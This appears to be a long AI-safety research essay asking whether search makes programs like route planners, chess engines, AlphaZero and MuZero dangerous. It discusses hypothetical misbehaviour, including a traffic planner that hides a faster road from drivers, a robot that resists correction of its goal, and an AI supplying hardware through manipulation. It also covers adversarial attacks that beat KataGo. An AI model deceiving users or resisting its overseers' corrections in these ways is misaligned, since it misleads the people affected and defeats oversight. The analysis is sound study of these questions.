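A hub label lists the travel times between one junction and a well-chosen set of others, called hubs. To answer a query, the program adds the two travel times through each hub that appears in the labels of both the start and the destination, and takes the smallest total. A full table of travel times between every pair of junctions would need more than a petabyte of memory, so nobody uses one.

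All five methods give the same answers. Under the search criterion, the first is clearly a searcher, but the last is not, because it only reads one number from memory. Nearly all the searching has been done in advance. If search made a route planner dangerous, it would be odd for the danger to disappear when an engineer added enough memory to store the results beforehand.

### Travel times as given numbers

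These methods are given the travel time for each road and don't calculate it themselves. The Western European test network has 13 categories of road, and a road in category 12 counts as 120 km/h whatever the conditions. *How Google Maps uses AI to forecast traffic* (Wang, 2026) explains that Google Maps instead combines live data from its users with historical data, but the search still treats the forecast as a number attached to each road.

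Engineers use this separation to do the slow part of the preparation once, using only the pattern of roads, and then load new travel times whenever traffic changes. The method in *Customizable Contraction Hierarchies* (2014) loaded a complete new set of times for Western Europe in about 0.6 seconds on 16 processor threads. Some planners store a travel time for each hour of the day, which lets them anticipate the rush hour, but even these times do not depend on what the planner is about to advise.

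### Google Maps as a model for safe AI

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps as his main example of a "tool" in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a forum post, reproduces the argument. Google Maps considers several routes, scores them and displays the best. A user who dislikes that route can change the settings and get another. Karnofsky saw no reason for such a program to trick anyone.

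Holden Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, while an agent carries out the action. He argued that programmers can separate these two steps in nearly all existing software, so they can always have the program summarise instead of act. His examples included the chess engine Rybka and IBM's Watson, which gave its answers aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but could just as easily have listed its top candidates with their scores.

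A year earlier, Karnofsky had discussed the idea with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Tallinn worried that somebody could attach a trivial "master" program that keeps asking the system what to do and does it. For example, the program could ask which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that such a general system would be enormously dangerous, though he worried more about what its human user might want. He added that "Google Maps doesn't drive your car" unless you connect the two, which he thought was neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person.

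Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities. Taking out the driver removes someone who might notice a mistake, but it doesn't give the route planner's search anything new to plan with.

### Two replies to Karnofsky

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that Google Maps does not check every route, and guessed that its engineers would start with something like A*. If that were too slow, they might use a weighted version, which exaggerates the estimate of the time remaining and guarantees only a route within a known factor of the best. On general problems no program will get near the best answer, so its suggestions will depend partly on which answers its algorithm can easily reach.

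Yudkowsky also argued that a general advisor modelled on Google Maps would need four components that nobody knew how to build. It would have to understand what the user wants, predict the consequences of actions, find good plans without trying them all, and explain the result. Explaining is hard because the full reason for a plan can be enormous. Deep Blue's full reason for recommending a pawn move, for example, is a tree of billions of positions. Requiring the plan to be understandable, or scoring it by how people react, creates other problems. In an example he borrowed, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program gives a hopeless prognosis because it predicts that the patient will respond with suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

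Engineers have built all four components for roads. The user types in a destination, the world model is a list of roads with travel times, the planning can be exact, and the explanation is a line on a map. So the reply does little to weaken the claim that Google Maps is safe. But it shows that Google Maps is weak evidence about a general advisor, which would lack the parts that make the app easy to trust.

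Yudkowsky also argued that most software acts without human approval. A computer reallocates its memory automatically, and a car applies stability control without waiting for the driver. Human advice is often too slow or adds too little, so engineers leave it out.

In *Tools versus agents*, Stuart Armstrong tested the distinction by imagining a superintelligent tool asked to prevent human suffering. It might list "kill all humans" above "cure all diseases", and a person could pick the second. But a real list would be very long, and its entries would look more like "fund that research lab, send this email". Users would depend on the program's summaries, so Armstrong concluded that writing good summaries is nearly the whole problem. People could not check the summaries by choosing from a list of them either, because they would not know what each one summarized.

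Armstrong did find one real difference. An agent could start on a plan that begins "First, kill Abdul. Then kill Beatrice", whereas a tool's users would stop after the first step or two. A tool that took this into account would therefore offer only plans that people would not want to stop until it was too late. But he thought tool AI seemed very effective for getting from one town to the next.

I think the crux, which one commenter on his post identified, is whether a plan's score depends on how people will react to seeing it. If it does, the program can favor plans because they appeal to people. An ordinary route planner scores a route by adding up the times on its roads, and the driver's reaction to the screen doesn't affect the score. That is a better explanation for why it doesn't trick the driver than the fact that it only displays its answer.

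### How many answers could anyone check in advance?

In reply to *Chess bots do not have goals*, the MIRI employee suggested checking every output of a chess program in advance. This would be a small job, because the notation engines use has only 1,968 possible moves, counting each choice of piece when a pawn promotes. The employee thought the same check would probably work for systems with many times more outputs.

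People cannot check every route individually, because Western Europe's 18 million junctions make more than 300 trillion pairs of start and destination. But every route is a chain of road segments, and the network has only 42.5 million of those, so people can check the segments instead. If each segment is safe to drive, nearly every route is too.

Whether a road segment is safe depends on who is driving and when. Most consumer apps ignore low bridges, weight limits and tight turns, according to CCJ's *Google adds large vehicle routing capability for trucking fleets* (2026), which reports the launch of a Google service that accounts for them. A route that is safe for a car can leave a lorry stuck under a bridge. Maps also go out of date. In September 2022 a man in Hickory, North Carolina, died after driving at night off a bridge that had collapsed nine years earlier. His family alleges in a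 lawsuit that Google Maps directed him there and that local people had reported the missing bridge to Google.

In that case, a person carried out the route and the output was readable. Drivers catch a bad instruction only if they can see what is wrong in time, and the route on the screen looks the same whether or not the bridge is there. A short output can also be harmful for reasons nobody would spot by reading it, as with the factors of an encryption key.

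The chess post's author replied that the narrowness of a program's training matters more than the number of outputs it can produce. A language model trained on chess can print any text, but it might become good at the game without acquiring any desire to win. Route planners can't settle this disagreement, because their outputs are all chains of roads and nobody trains the search itself.

Navigation apps are also beginning to produce other kinds of output. In November 2025 Google announced that its Gemini assistant would work inside Maps, where a driver can ask it to find a restaurant along the way, report an accident or add an event to a calendar. The driver requests these small actions, but nobody could list every possible action in advance.

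### The same advice for 3,000 drivers

A driver approves a route for one car, but a popular app affects a city through all its routes together, which no driver sees. *Braess's paradox* shows how advice that is good for each driver individually can leave all of them worse off when everyone follows it.

Suppose 3,000 people drive from a suburb to a city each morning. One route takes a narrow road to village X and then a motorway. The other takes a motorway to village Y and then a narrow road. Each motorway takes 40 minutes however busy it is, and each narrow road takes one minute per 100 cars. The drivers split evenly, so everyone needs 15 + 40 = 55 minutes.

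Now the council opens a link road from X to Y that takes 2 minutes. The first driver to use it takes both narrow roads and arrives in about 15 + 2 + 15 = 32 minutes. Even with all 3,000 cars on a narrow road, that road plus the link takes 32 minutes, less than the 40 minutes on a motorway. A planner that gives each driver the fastest route therefore sends everyone over the link, and the trip takes 30 + 2 + 30 = 62 minutes. No driver can save time by switching back to a motorway alone, because that trip would take 70 minutes.

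| Arrangement | Drivers via X only | Drivers via Y only | Drivers using the link | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the link opens | 1,500 | 1,500 | – | 55 minutes |
| Each driver takes the fastest route | 0 | 0 | 3,000 | 62 minutes |
| Lowest average | 1,100 | 1,100 | 800 | 53.9 minutes |

In the second row, the planner makes every trip seven minutes longer, even though each search is exact. The time on each narrow road depends on the routes the planner gives other drivers, but each search treats that time as fixed. The harm comes from leaving this dependence out of the model, so a stronger search would not help.

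Richard Ngo judged a GPS navigator to be consequentialist only to a limited extent. His *AGI safety from first principles* distinguishes systems that seek power from systems that gain it without aiming at it, for example because people hand it to them. The second category fits this case better, because drivers have handed navigation apps a good deal of influence over traffic, and nothing in the apps' searches represents that influence.

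Simulations suggest that route planners can both improve and worsen traffic. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) tested routes from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and TomTom while varying the share of drivers who followed them. The recommended routes crowded onto fewer roads as more drivers followed them. The services cut carbon dioxide emissions in light traffic. In heavy traffic, they cut emissions when few drivers used them, but the benefit shrank as more joined, and sometimes reversed. The study also cites documented cases in which navigation apps caused local congestion. Google researchers Arora, Cabannes and colleagues simulated Salt Lake City and found that Google Maps users saved an average of 6.5 per cent of their travel time and 1.7 per cent of their emissions. Both results can hold, since an app can help its users on average and still jam particular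 streets.

### Sending some drivers the long way

A planner could avoid the paradox by optimising the traffic as a whole. In *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, Çolak, Lima and González modelled central routing that gives varying weight to the common good, and found that a moderate weight was enough to save significant travel time. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) reports that socially optimal routing could cut the time lost in congestion by up to 30 per cent, or between one and three minutes for each traveller.

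Google has tried a mild version on real roads. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes a six-month experiment in ten large American cities. The researchers chose about 100 congested road segments in each city and, on alternate days, added a penalty to them in Google Maps' route calculations. The app then preferred other routes with similar travel times, which changed fewer than 2 per cent of trips. Median speeds rose by about 2 per cent on the chosen segments and by about 0.35 per cent across all the affected segments, including those that took the diverted cars.

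The researchers changed traffic in ten cities by changing some of the numbers given to the search. In the opinion piece *Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent*, Smith (2026) objected that the drivers had not agreed to take part. Each driver could read the route and was free to ignore it, but could not tell from the map which numbers had produced it.

Besides drawing the route, a planner could show a proof that it is the fastest. On the small map, it could label A with 7, B with 3, C with 6 and D with 0. No road takes less time than the difference between the numbers at its ends, so every route from A to D takes at least 7 minutes. A–B–D takes 7 minutes, so it must be the fastest. Anyone could check this, much as they can check a SAT solver's proof. But the proof would show only that the route is best for the travel times somebody entered, and the experiment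 altered those times.

To reach the lowest average in the Braess example, the planner has to send 2,200 people on 59-minute trips when each of them could make the trip in 40 minutes on the link road. If it shows them both options, they will take the link and the average will go back to 62 minutes. If its search also covered what to display, and it scored each display by the resulting average trip, it would need to predict how drivers react. It would then find that hiding the link from 2,200 of them works best, even if nobody had programmed it to deceive anyone.

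Google's experiment stayed well short of that. The researchers picked the segments in advance from past congestion, and the alternatives took about as long, so drivers had little reason to refuse them. *Introducing Mobility AI* (Arora and Kuznetsov, 2025) describes tools Google is building to help transport agencies measure, simulate and optimise traffic. If a planner optimised a whole city's traffic, drivers could still refuse its routes. But if it also predicted refusals, it would favour routes that few drivers refuse, and their approval would be a much weaker check than it is on an ordinary route.

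## Does a fixed evaluation function make search harmless?

Search programs aren't necessarily harmless just because nothing a search finds can change their evaluation function. In Google's traffic experiment, researchers changed the penalties on some roads from one day to the next, but no search could change them. The planner in the Braess example also had a fixed function, and it still made everyone's trip longer.

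"Fixed" can mean at least three things here:

- people wrote the function, choosing what it counts and how much
- training produced the function, and the developers then froze it
- the function stays the same while the program runs, wherever it came from

Over the past decade, chess programmers have largely replaced hand-written evaluation functions with learned ones, so chess is a good test of whether the difference matters for safety.

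### From hand-written terms to a small network

Stockfish 8 won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) with an evaluation function that people had written. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, list its terms, which include material, mobility, pawn structure, king safety and a bonus for keeping both bishops. The engine multiplied each term by a weight and added the results:

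$$v(s) = \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(s)$$

Here $\phi_i(s)$ is the value of term *i* in position *s*, and $w_i$ is its weight. Suppose White is a pawn up (+1.0) and has both bishops (+0.3) but an exposed king (−0.5). The score is +0.8, and a reader can see which terms produced it. Even then, the developers set the weights partly by automatic tuning, so the function was never entirely hand-written.

In August 2020 they added an alternative, an efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE), which is a design first used for shogi (Japanese chess). They trained it on millions of positions that an engine had scored by searching to a moderate depth. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that the network gained about 90 Elo points over the hand-written function in two test runs totalling 100,000 games.

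The network has to be fast because alpha-beta search needs millions of scores per second. *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (cp4space, 2021), a blog post about an early version, explains where the speed comes from. The input is a list of 41,024 entries, nearly all zero. Each piece other than the kings switches on one entry, and each entry has its own column of 256 weights. The first layer adds together the columns for the entries that are on, which number 30 at the start of a game. An ordinary move by a piece other than a king changes only two entries, so the program subtracts one column and adds another. The remaining layers are small enough to recompute each time.

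Stockfish 19 uses a much-revised version of this network. Its developers trained it on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored with a strong network from Leela Chess Zero, a rival engine. Nobody wrote the function by hand, and nobody can read it the way a programmer could read the old list of terms. Choosing the training positions is also partly a craft. *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset* (2024) describes the available advice as vague and lacking explanations of why the techniques work.

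This change made Stockfish stronger and harder to understand, but the engine remained a tool. So its harmlessness doesn't depend on people having written its evaluation function by hand.

### AlphaZero learns its own evaluation

The Leela project is an open-source recreation of AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind described in a 2017 preprint and in the journal *Science* the following year. AlphaZero started with a randomly initialised neural network and the rules of chess. Given a position, the network returns two outputs. One, **p**, is a probability for each possible move. The other, *v*, estimates the result of the game on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Training repeats four steps:

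1. AlphaZero plays a game against itself, running 800 simulations with the current network before each move.
2. For every position, it records **π**, the share of simulations that went to each move, and *z*, the final result.
3. Gradient descent adjusts the network so that *v* moves closer to *z* and **p** moves closer to **π**.
4. The adjusted network guides the next games.

The third step reduces this loss, where θ stands for the network's weights:

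$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from those the search produced, and the last discourages large weights. The search plays better than the network alone, so training the network to copy the search improves it, which makes the next search stronger.

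The search is a Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation starts from the current position and moves down the tree, at every step choosing the move *a* with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

This is the selection formula of AlphaGo Zero, the earlier Go program whose search AlphaZero reuses. *Q* is the average result of the simulations that have tried the move, *P* is the network's probability for it, *N(s,a)* is the number of simulations that have tried it, and *N(s)* is the total number for the position. The constant *c* (unrelated to the one in the loss) sets how much the program explores. Here is the calculation after 100 simulations with *c* set to 1.

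| Move | *P* | Simulations | *Q* | Exploration term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 80 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.3 | 15 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.1 | 5 | −0.20 | 0.17 | −0.03 |

The next simulation tries B, because B looks almost as good as A but has had few simulations. It continues until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The network scores that position, and the program updates the averages along the path. If the search stopped now, AlphaZero would play A, the move with the most simulations.

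AlphaZero's training took nine hours and 44 million games. Google used 5,000 of its specialised processors to play the games and 64 more to train the network. DeepMind then played AlphaZero against Stockfish 8 in 100 games at one minute per move. AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It searched about 80,000 positions per second, and Stockfish searched about 70 million.

AlphaZero's evaluation function changed 700,000 times during its nine hours of training. Search supplied much of the data for these changes, so what it found affected which positions the program rated as good. Only the scoring of finished games stayed the same, because the rules of chess determine who has won. If a changeable evaluation function were enough to make a searching program dangerous, AlphaZero would have been dangerous during training, but it only got better at board games.

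Learned evaluation is now standard among the strongest engines, but AlphaZero's style of search has not displaced alpha-beta. In 2026, Stockfish won TCEC's main title for the twelfth season running, beating the newcomer Reckless 59–41 (Chessdom, *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*). Leela, the previous season's runner-up, missed this final but has beaten Stockfish in some of TCEC's shorter events. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) credit those wins to a transformer network that treats each square of the board as a unit of input, and find that it improves Leela by over 100 Elo points.

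### Search looks for mistakes in the evaluation

Suppose a position has 30 equally good moves, and the evaluation function scores 29 of them correctly but overrates the other by two pawns. A program that examined three moves at random would play the overrated one a tenth of the time, while a program that examined all 30 would play it every time. A wider search is more likely to find the best candidate, but also more likely to find the one that the evaluation function overrates most.

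The search method affects how far such errors spread. Silver and colleagues point out that alpha-beta passes the largest errors up to the root of the tree, since it keeps the highest or lowest score at each level. Monte Carlo tree search averages scores, so errors tend to cancel. If 100 positions each have an independent error of about half a pawn, the average is off by only about a twentieth of a pawn. But if all 100 positions share a feature that the network misjudges in the same way, averaging doesn't reduce the error.

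Looking further ahead also corrects many errors, because a bad move's consequences often appear a few plies later. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) tested one network with different amounts of search. The network rated 1,658 Elo when it played directly from its move probabilities and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. The last tenfold increase in searches added only 137 points. So search corrects most errors, but the dangerous ones are those that the evaluation function repeats all the way down the tree. The Go program KataGo had such an error.

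### Beating KataGo

In Go, two players place stones on a grid to surround territory, and a player loses any group of stones that has no empty points next to it. KataGo learned the game by self-play, much as AlphaZero did, and is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

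They started the adversary from random weights and had it play against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. During its search, the adversary queried KataGo's network to predict the replies, but it had no access to the network's weights. The first opponent was an early, weak version of KataGo. As the adversary began to win, the researchers moved on to stronger versions and then to more search.

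The first adversary, trained with 0.13 per cent as much computation as KataGo, won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After the researchers added a hand-written rule about when KataGo may pass, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

Repeating the attack against the repaired KataGo produced a different exploit. The new adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses one move before the capture. More search helped KataGo, but not enough to stop the attack.

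| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 simulations | 97% |
| 1 million simulations | 82% |
| 10 million simulations | 72% |

The last two figures come from 50 games each. At 10 million simulations, a move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer.

The adversary loses to amateurs, but people can learn its strategy. One of the researchers, a strong player, studied its games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90 per cent of the time without computer help. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, enough for a professional to beat practically anyone.

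KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions where the trick was under way. The old adversary won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023, even with KataGo using only 32 simulations per move. After training for about half as long as it had the first time, the adversary won 47 per cent of games against the same network at 4,096 simulations per move.

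Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. The first was KataGo's continuing programme of training on such positions. The second was nine rounds in which an adversary learned to beat KataGo and KataGo then trained against it. The third was a different type of network, in case the flaw came from KataGo's convolutional design, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board. They trained new adversaries against each defence.

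| Defence | KataGo's search per move | New adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Training on known attack positions, to May 2024 | 65,536 simulations | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 simulations | 42% |
| Transformer network instead of a convolutional one | 65,536 simulations | 78% |

All three of these adversaries used a version of the ring. Another found a new exploit, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recovering. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes these weaknesses, since a program that practises only against itself may never meet the positions it misjudges.

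Freezing the network made the attack easier, because the adversary could train indefinitely against an opponent that did not change after losing. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the program during an attack, which would mean giving up a fixed evaluation function for safety.

KataGo's evaluation function was badly wrong about a whole class of positions, and its search did not correct the error. Its users lost some games of Go, but nobody was harmed, because the search only placed stones on a board. Tseng and colleagues expect robustness to be even harder to achieve in open-ended applications. If they are right, a fixed evaluation function is poor protection when a system searches over actions in the world, where a persistent error could do more damage than losing a game.

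### Chess without search

The reverse experiment is to remove the search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues took 10 million games that people had played online and had Stockfish 16 score every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion scores and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They then trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to predict the scores. To play, the transformer scores each legal move once and picks the best, without looking at any reply.

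The network was rated 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. Against other programs there, it was rated only 2299. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer the label "master", because online ratings tend to be high and nobody has tested these networks in slow games. Even so, the network would beat the great majority of chess players.

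Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela with search turned off. The ratings below can be compared with one another, but not with ratings from games against people.

| Program | Network's most probable move | Best-scoring legal move, no look-ahead | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | – | 2299 | – |
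| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | – | – | 2935 |

In the last column, AlphaZero and Leela used 400 simulations per move, about half of what AlphaZero used in training. Monroe and colleagues have since reached a rating of 2374 with a version of Leela's transformer that plays its most probable move. They tied their rating scale to Ruoss and colleagues' 270-million-parameter network, which uses about fifty times as much computation per move.

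Scoring about 30 legal moves and keeping the best is technically a search, though a tiny one. A program that plays the move its network rates most probable doesn't do even that, yet it plays strong chess. It raises the same problem for the search criterion as the route planner that reads travel times from a table, because in both cases someone ran the searches beforehand.

The criterion has some merit, though. A network trained to imitate Stockfish is unlikely to become much better than Stockfish, as Ruoss and colleagues note, whereas AlphaZero's search helped it surpass every program it could have copied. Search also handles unfamiliar positions better. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) puts the 270-million-parameter network closer to amateur level at Chess960, which shuffles the starting position, while Stockfish has won five TCEC titles in that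 game. Without search, the network could also switch between two winning plans and complete neither, so Ruoss and colleagues had it consult Stockfish when several moves all seemed to win. Search seems to be a good sign that a program can find things its makers didn't put there, which is a reason to watch searching programs more closely but not yet a reason to call them agents.

A harder problem for the criterion is that a network may search internally. Miłosz and colleagues describe earlier studies that found signs that Leela's networks had learned to look ahead. One of them, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), examined puzzles with a single winning move. The network often found that move in its middle layers, but its last layer replaced it with a safer one. Nobody programmed this look-ahead, and researchers found it only by examining the network's internal activity. Hubinger and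 colleagues worried about this kind of search.

Such a network can also improve through training that gives it no search results to copy. Miłosz and colleagues trained Leela's transformer further on games against itself, in which it chose every move without search. After about 2,000 training steps, its accuracy on a set of 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9 to 94.9 per cent, and on forced mates in four moves from 77 to 81 per cent. Its playing strength barely changed. A comparison network trained only on puzzles improved more at puzzles but lost about 260 Elo points in games.

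### A fixed goal that defends itself

Omohundro's chess robot also has a fixed evaluation function, which counts only the games it wins. The robot works to keep that function fixed, so it resists being made to play checkers. The fixed goal is a source of trouble here because an owner who noticed a mistake in it might have to overcome the robot's resistance to correct it.

Stockfish's developers have redesigned its network many times, and the engine has never resisted, because its search tree doesn't include the network or the power supply. AlphaZero's evaluation function is just as limited, since its input for chess is 7,616 numbers that describe the last eight positions, the castling rights and a few counts.

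The robot and the engine might both give one point for a win, but the robot's function covers games won in the world. It would count a win even if the opponent resigned because the robot had threatened him, or if the game took place only because the robot had hidden its owner's keys. An engine's function scores an arrangement of pieces, which is the same whatever made the opponent resign.

An engine's evaluation function is harmless because it applies only to board positions. Fixing the function adds little safety. AlphaZero's changed constantly during training without becoming dangerous, and the robot's is dangerous even though it never changes. The route planner falls between the engine and the robot, since its score covers a small part of the world, the time cars spend on roads, and it can do some damage there.

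## What changes when a program learns its own model of the game?

A contributor to an AI safety forum argued that AlphaGo Zero, the Go program whose search AlphaZero reuses, would not turn the world into computers to find better Go moves, however much computing power it had. The contributor thought this would hold even if some series of moves could manipulate people into supplying the hardware.

The argument rests on how the program trains and what its search contains. In training, the network learns to copy the results of a tree search, which draws it towards perfect Go and not towards moves that would lead to better Go in future. The search contains only the rules of Go, so nothing in it could reveal that people exist or that the program runs on a particular computer. Someone who agreed said that finding the best move in a tree of Go positions is safe, but finding the best move when a man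 in the next room hates computers and will try to turn this one off is dangerous.

The point about the search assumes that programmers wrote the rules into it. MuZero, which DeepMind described in 2019, has no written rules in its search. It learns a model of the game from its own play, so reading the code is no longer enough to tell what the search can represent.

### Three networks in place of the rules

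AlphaZero's search used the rules to work out the position after a move, list the legal moves in each position and recognise the end of a game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, which replaces all of this with a learned model. MuZero still receives a list of legal moves for the real, current position, so it never plays an illegal move, but it gets no such list for positions further down the search tree.

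The model consists of three neural networks:

- The representation network turns recent observations, such as board positions or frames of a video game, into a block of numbers called a hidden state.
- The dynamics network takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns the next hidden state and an immediate reward, such as points scored.
- The prediction network takes a hidden state and returns a probability for each action and an estimate of the future score.

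MuZero encodes the real position once, then searches using only hidden states. To examine a move and a reply, it applies the dynamics network twice and then the prediction network. Otherwise it uses AlphaZero's tree search, adjusted to count points scored before the game ends.

Suppose MuZero is playing a video game and compares two two-step plans. Its networks predict that plan A will score 0 points, then 10, and leave a position worth 50, while plan B will score 5, then 0, and leave a position worth 52. MuZero multiplies a score by 0.997 for each step into the future, so plan A is worth 0 + 9.97 + 49.70 = 59.7 and plan B is worth 5 + 0 + 51.69 = 56.7, and the program chooses A. If the 10 points come from a target that isn't there, A is worth only 49.7 and the program has chosen the wrong plan. Stockfish can also misjudge how good a position is, but its transition model can't mispredict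 the result of a move.

To train the networks, the program plays games using its search and stores them. It then picks a moment in a stored game, encodes it, and applies the dynamics network for five steps using the actions it really took. Training reduces this loss:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{k=0}^{5}\left[\,D_1(\hat{r}_k, u_k) + D_2(\hat{v}_k, z_k) + D_3(\hat{\mathbf{p}}_k, \boldsymbol{\pi}_k)\right] + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

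Here $\hat{r}_k$, $\hat{v}_k$ and $\hat{\mathbf{p}}_k$ are the reward, value and action probabilities that the model predicts *k* steps ahead, and each *D* measures how far a prediction is from its target. The first term compares the reward with $u$, the points actually scored. The second compares the value with $z$, which is the final result in a board game, or the score over the next few moves plus an estimate of the rest in a video game. The third pulls the probabilities towards $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, the search's preferences, and the last keeps the weights small. AlphaZero's loss also includes these last two terms.

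The training loss doesn't compare a hidden state with the real position, so a hidden state doesn't have to correspond to any board. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the program can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics" that make its planning most accurate. The hidden state can omit a decoration on the screen that never affects the score.

Training likewise pushes the model to represent a person only if doing so helps it predict rewards, values or moves. In board games, the training data includes only finished games, so a game that stopped because somebody cut the power would not appear in it.

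### How well it plays

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, with 800 simulations per move. Its chess input covers the last 100 positions, compared with eight for AlphaZero, because it needs that history to predict draws.

DeepMind also tested MuZero on 57 Atari video games, a common benchmark for learning programs. On a scale where a human tester scores 100 per cent, its median score was 2,041 per cent, against 1,921 per cent for R2D2, the previous best program, which learns without a model. MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 games and used about half as many frames of play.

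Longer searches helped MuZero far more in Go than in Atari. DeepMind trained it to play Go with about a tenth of a second of search per move, but with up to ten seconds it still matched AlphaZero, which searches with the true rules. In Atari, the gains levelled off at about 100 simulations, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate there.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes several successors to MuZero. Stochastic MuZero handles games of chance such as backgammon, Sampled MuZero handles very large or continuous sets of actions, and MuZero Unplugged learns from recorded play.

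### What the learned model contains

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained their own MuZero agents on three simple tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and playing the Atari game Breakout. They measured the gap between the points a series of actions earned and the points the model predicted. The gap was close to zero one or two steps ahead and grew with each further step.

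The model's accuracy also depended on how familiar the actions were. Jinke He and colleagues tested its predictions for every possible sequence of eight actions in the pole task and four in the others. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the worse the prediction tended to be. In the pole and landing tasks, a model from early in training also misjudged the better play that the same agent learned later. If the model gives a good plan a low rating, searching deeper won't help the agent find it.

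Normally the agent's policy, its learned action probabilities, steers the search towards promising moves. He and colleagues removed this guidance and used random play inside the model to score the results. The unguided search failed completely in the landing task and Breakout. It partly worked in the pole task, but far less well than the same search using the true rules. They conclude that the policy both saves time and keeps the search among actions that the model predicts well.

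Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, studied what MuZero's hidden states contain. They added a fourth network that learned to turn a hidden state back into a picture of the board or screen, and trained agents on small-board Go, Gomoku (five in a row) and three Atari games. The board pictures were accurate for positions like those in recent training games. For positions from the weak games at the start of training, stones were misplaced or blurred. Predictions 20 steps ahead were blurry even for familiar board games, and worse in Atari, where small moving objects often vanished. Adding the extra network also trains the hidden states to preserve the picture, so those of ordinary MuZero may preserve it less accurately.

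In Gomoku, the search tree contained illegal positions. Some branches placed a stone on an occupied point, and others continued after a player had won. The pictures of these positions were blurry, but the estimated result stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game. In Go, averaging during the search partly cancelled the errors in different positions. More search kept improving play in both board games, but in Breakout and Ms. Pacman it made play worse after a few thousand simulations.

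When the rules are written into a chess engine, a programmer can prove that no illegal position will enter its search tree. Nobody can prove this about MuZero, and its search trees for Gomoku do contain illegal positions, but these are only garbled boards. The model was trained only on boards and becomes unreliable once the search leaves familiar play, so a longer search would be unlikely to find a plan involving the computer's power supply.

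### From games to video files

DeepMind and Google applied MuZero to compressing video. The compression software gives each frame a number from 0 to 255, and a lower number means a better picture but a larger file. In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (2022), Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues trained MuZero on 20,000 clips lasting three to seven seconds. The program received statistics such as how much each frame moves, the quality and size of the frames so far, and the target size, but not the pictures themselves. At the same quality, their best version's files were on average 6.28 per cent smaller than those made by the software's usual method.

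The reward compared each attempt with a pair of running averages of the program's own results on the same clip and target. The program's training history affected its reward only through these averages, which were not among its inputs. Mandhane and colleagues used tree search during training but dropped it afterwards because the program has to choose the numbers quickly. The finished program takes the number to which its network gives the highest probability.

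*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents DreamerV3, which also acts without looking ahead. Its world model learns from the program's own experience to reconstruct observations and to predict rewards and whether the episode will continue. A second network, the actor, learns to choose actions by training on 16-step sequences that the world model generates. The same settings worked on more than 150 tasks, including Atari games and simulated robots. DreamerV3 was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human examples.

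The prediction about continuing matters for the off-switch question. Slightly simplified, the actor learns to maximise

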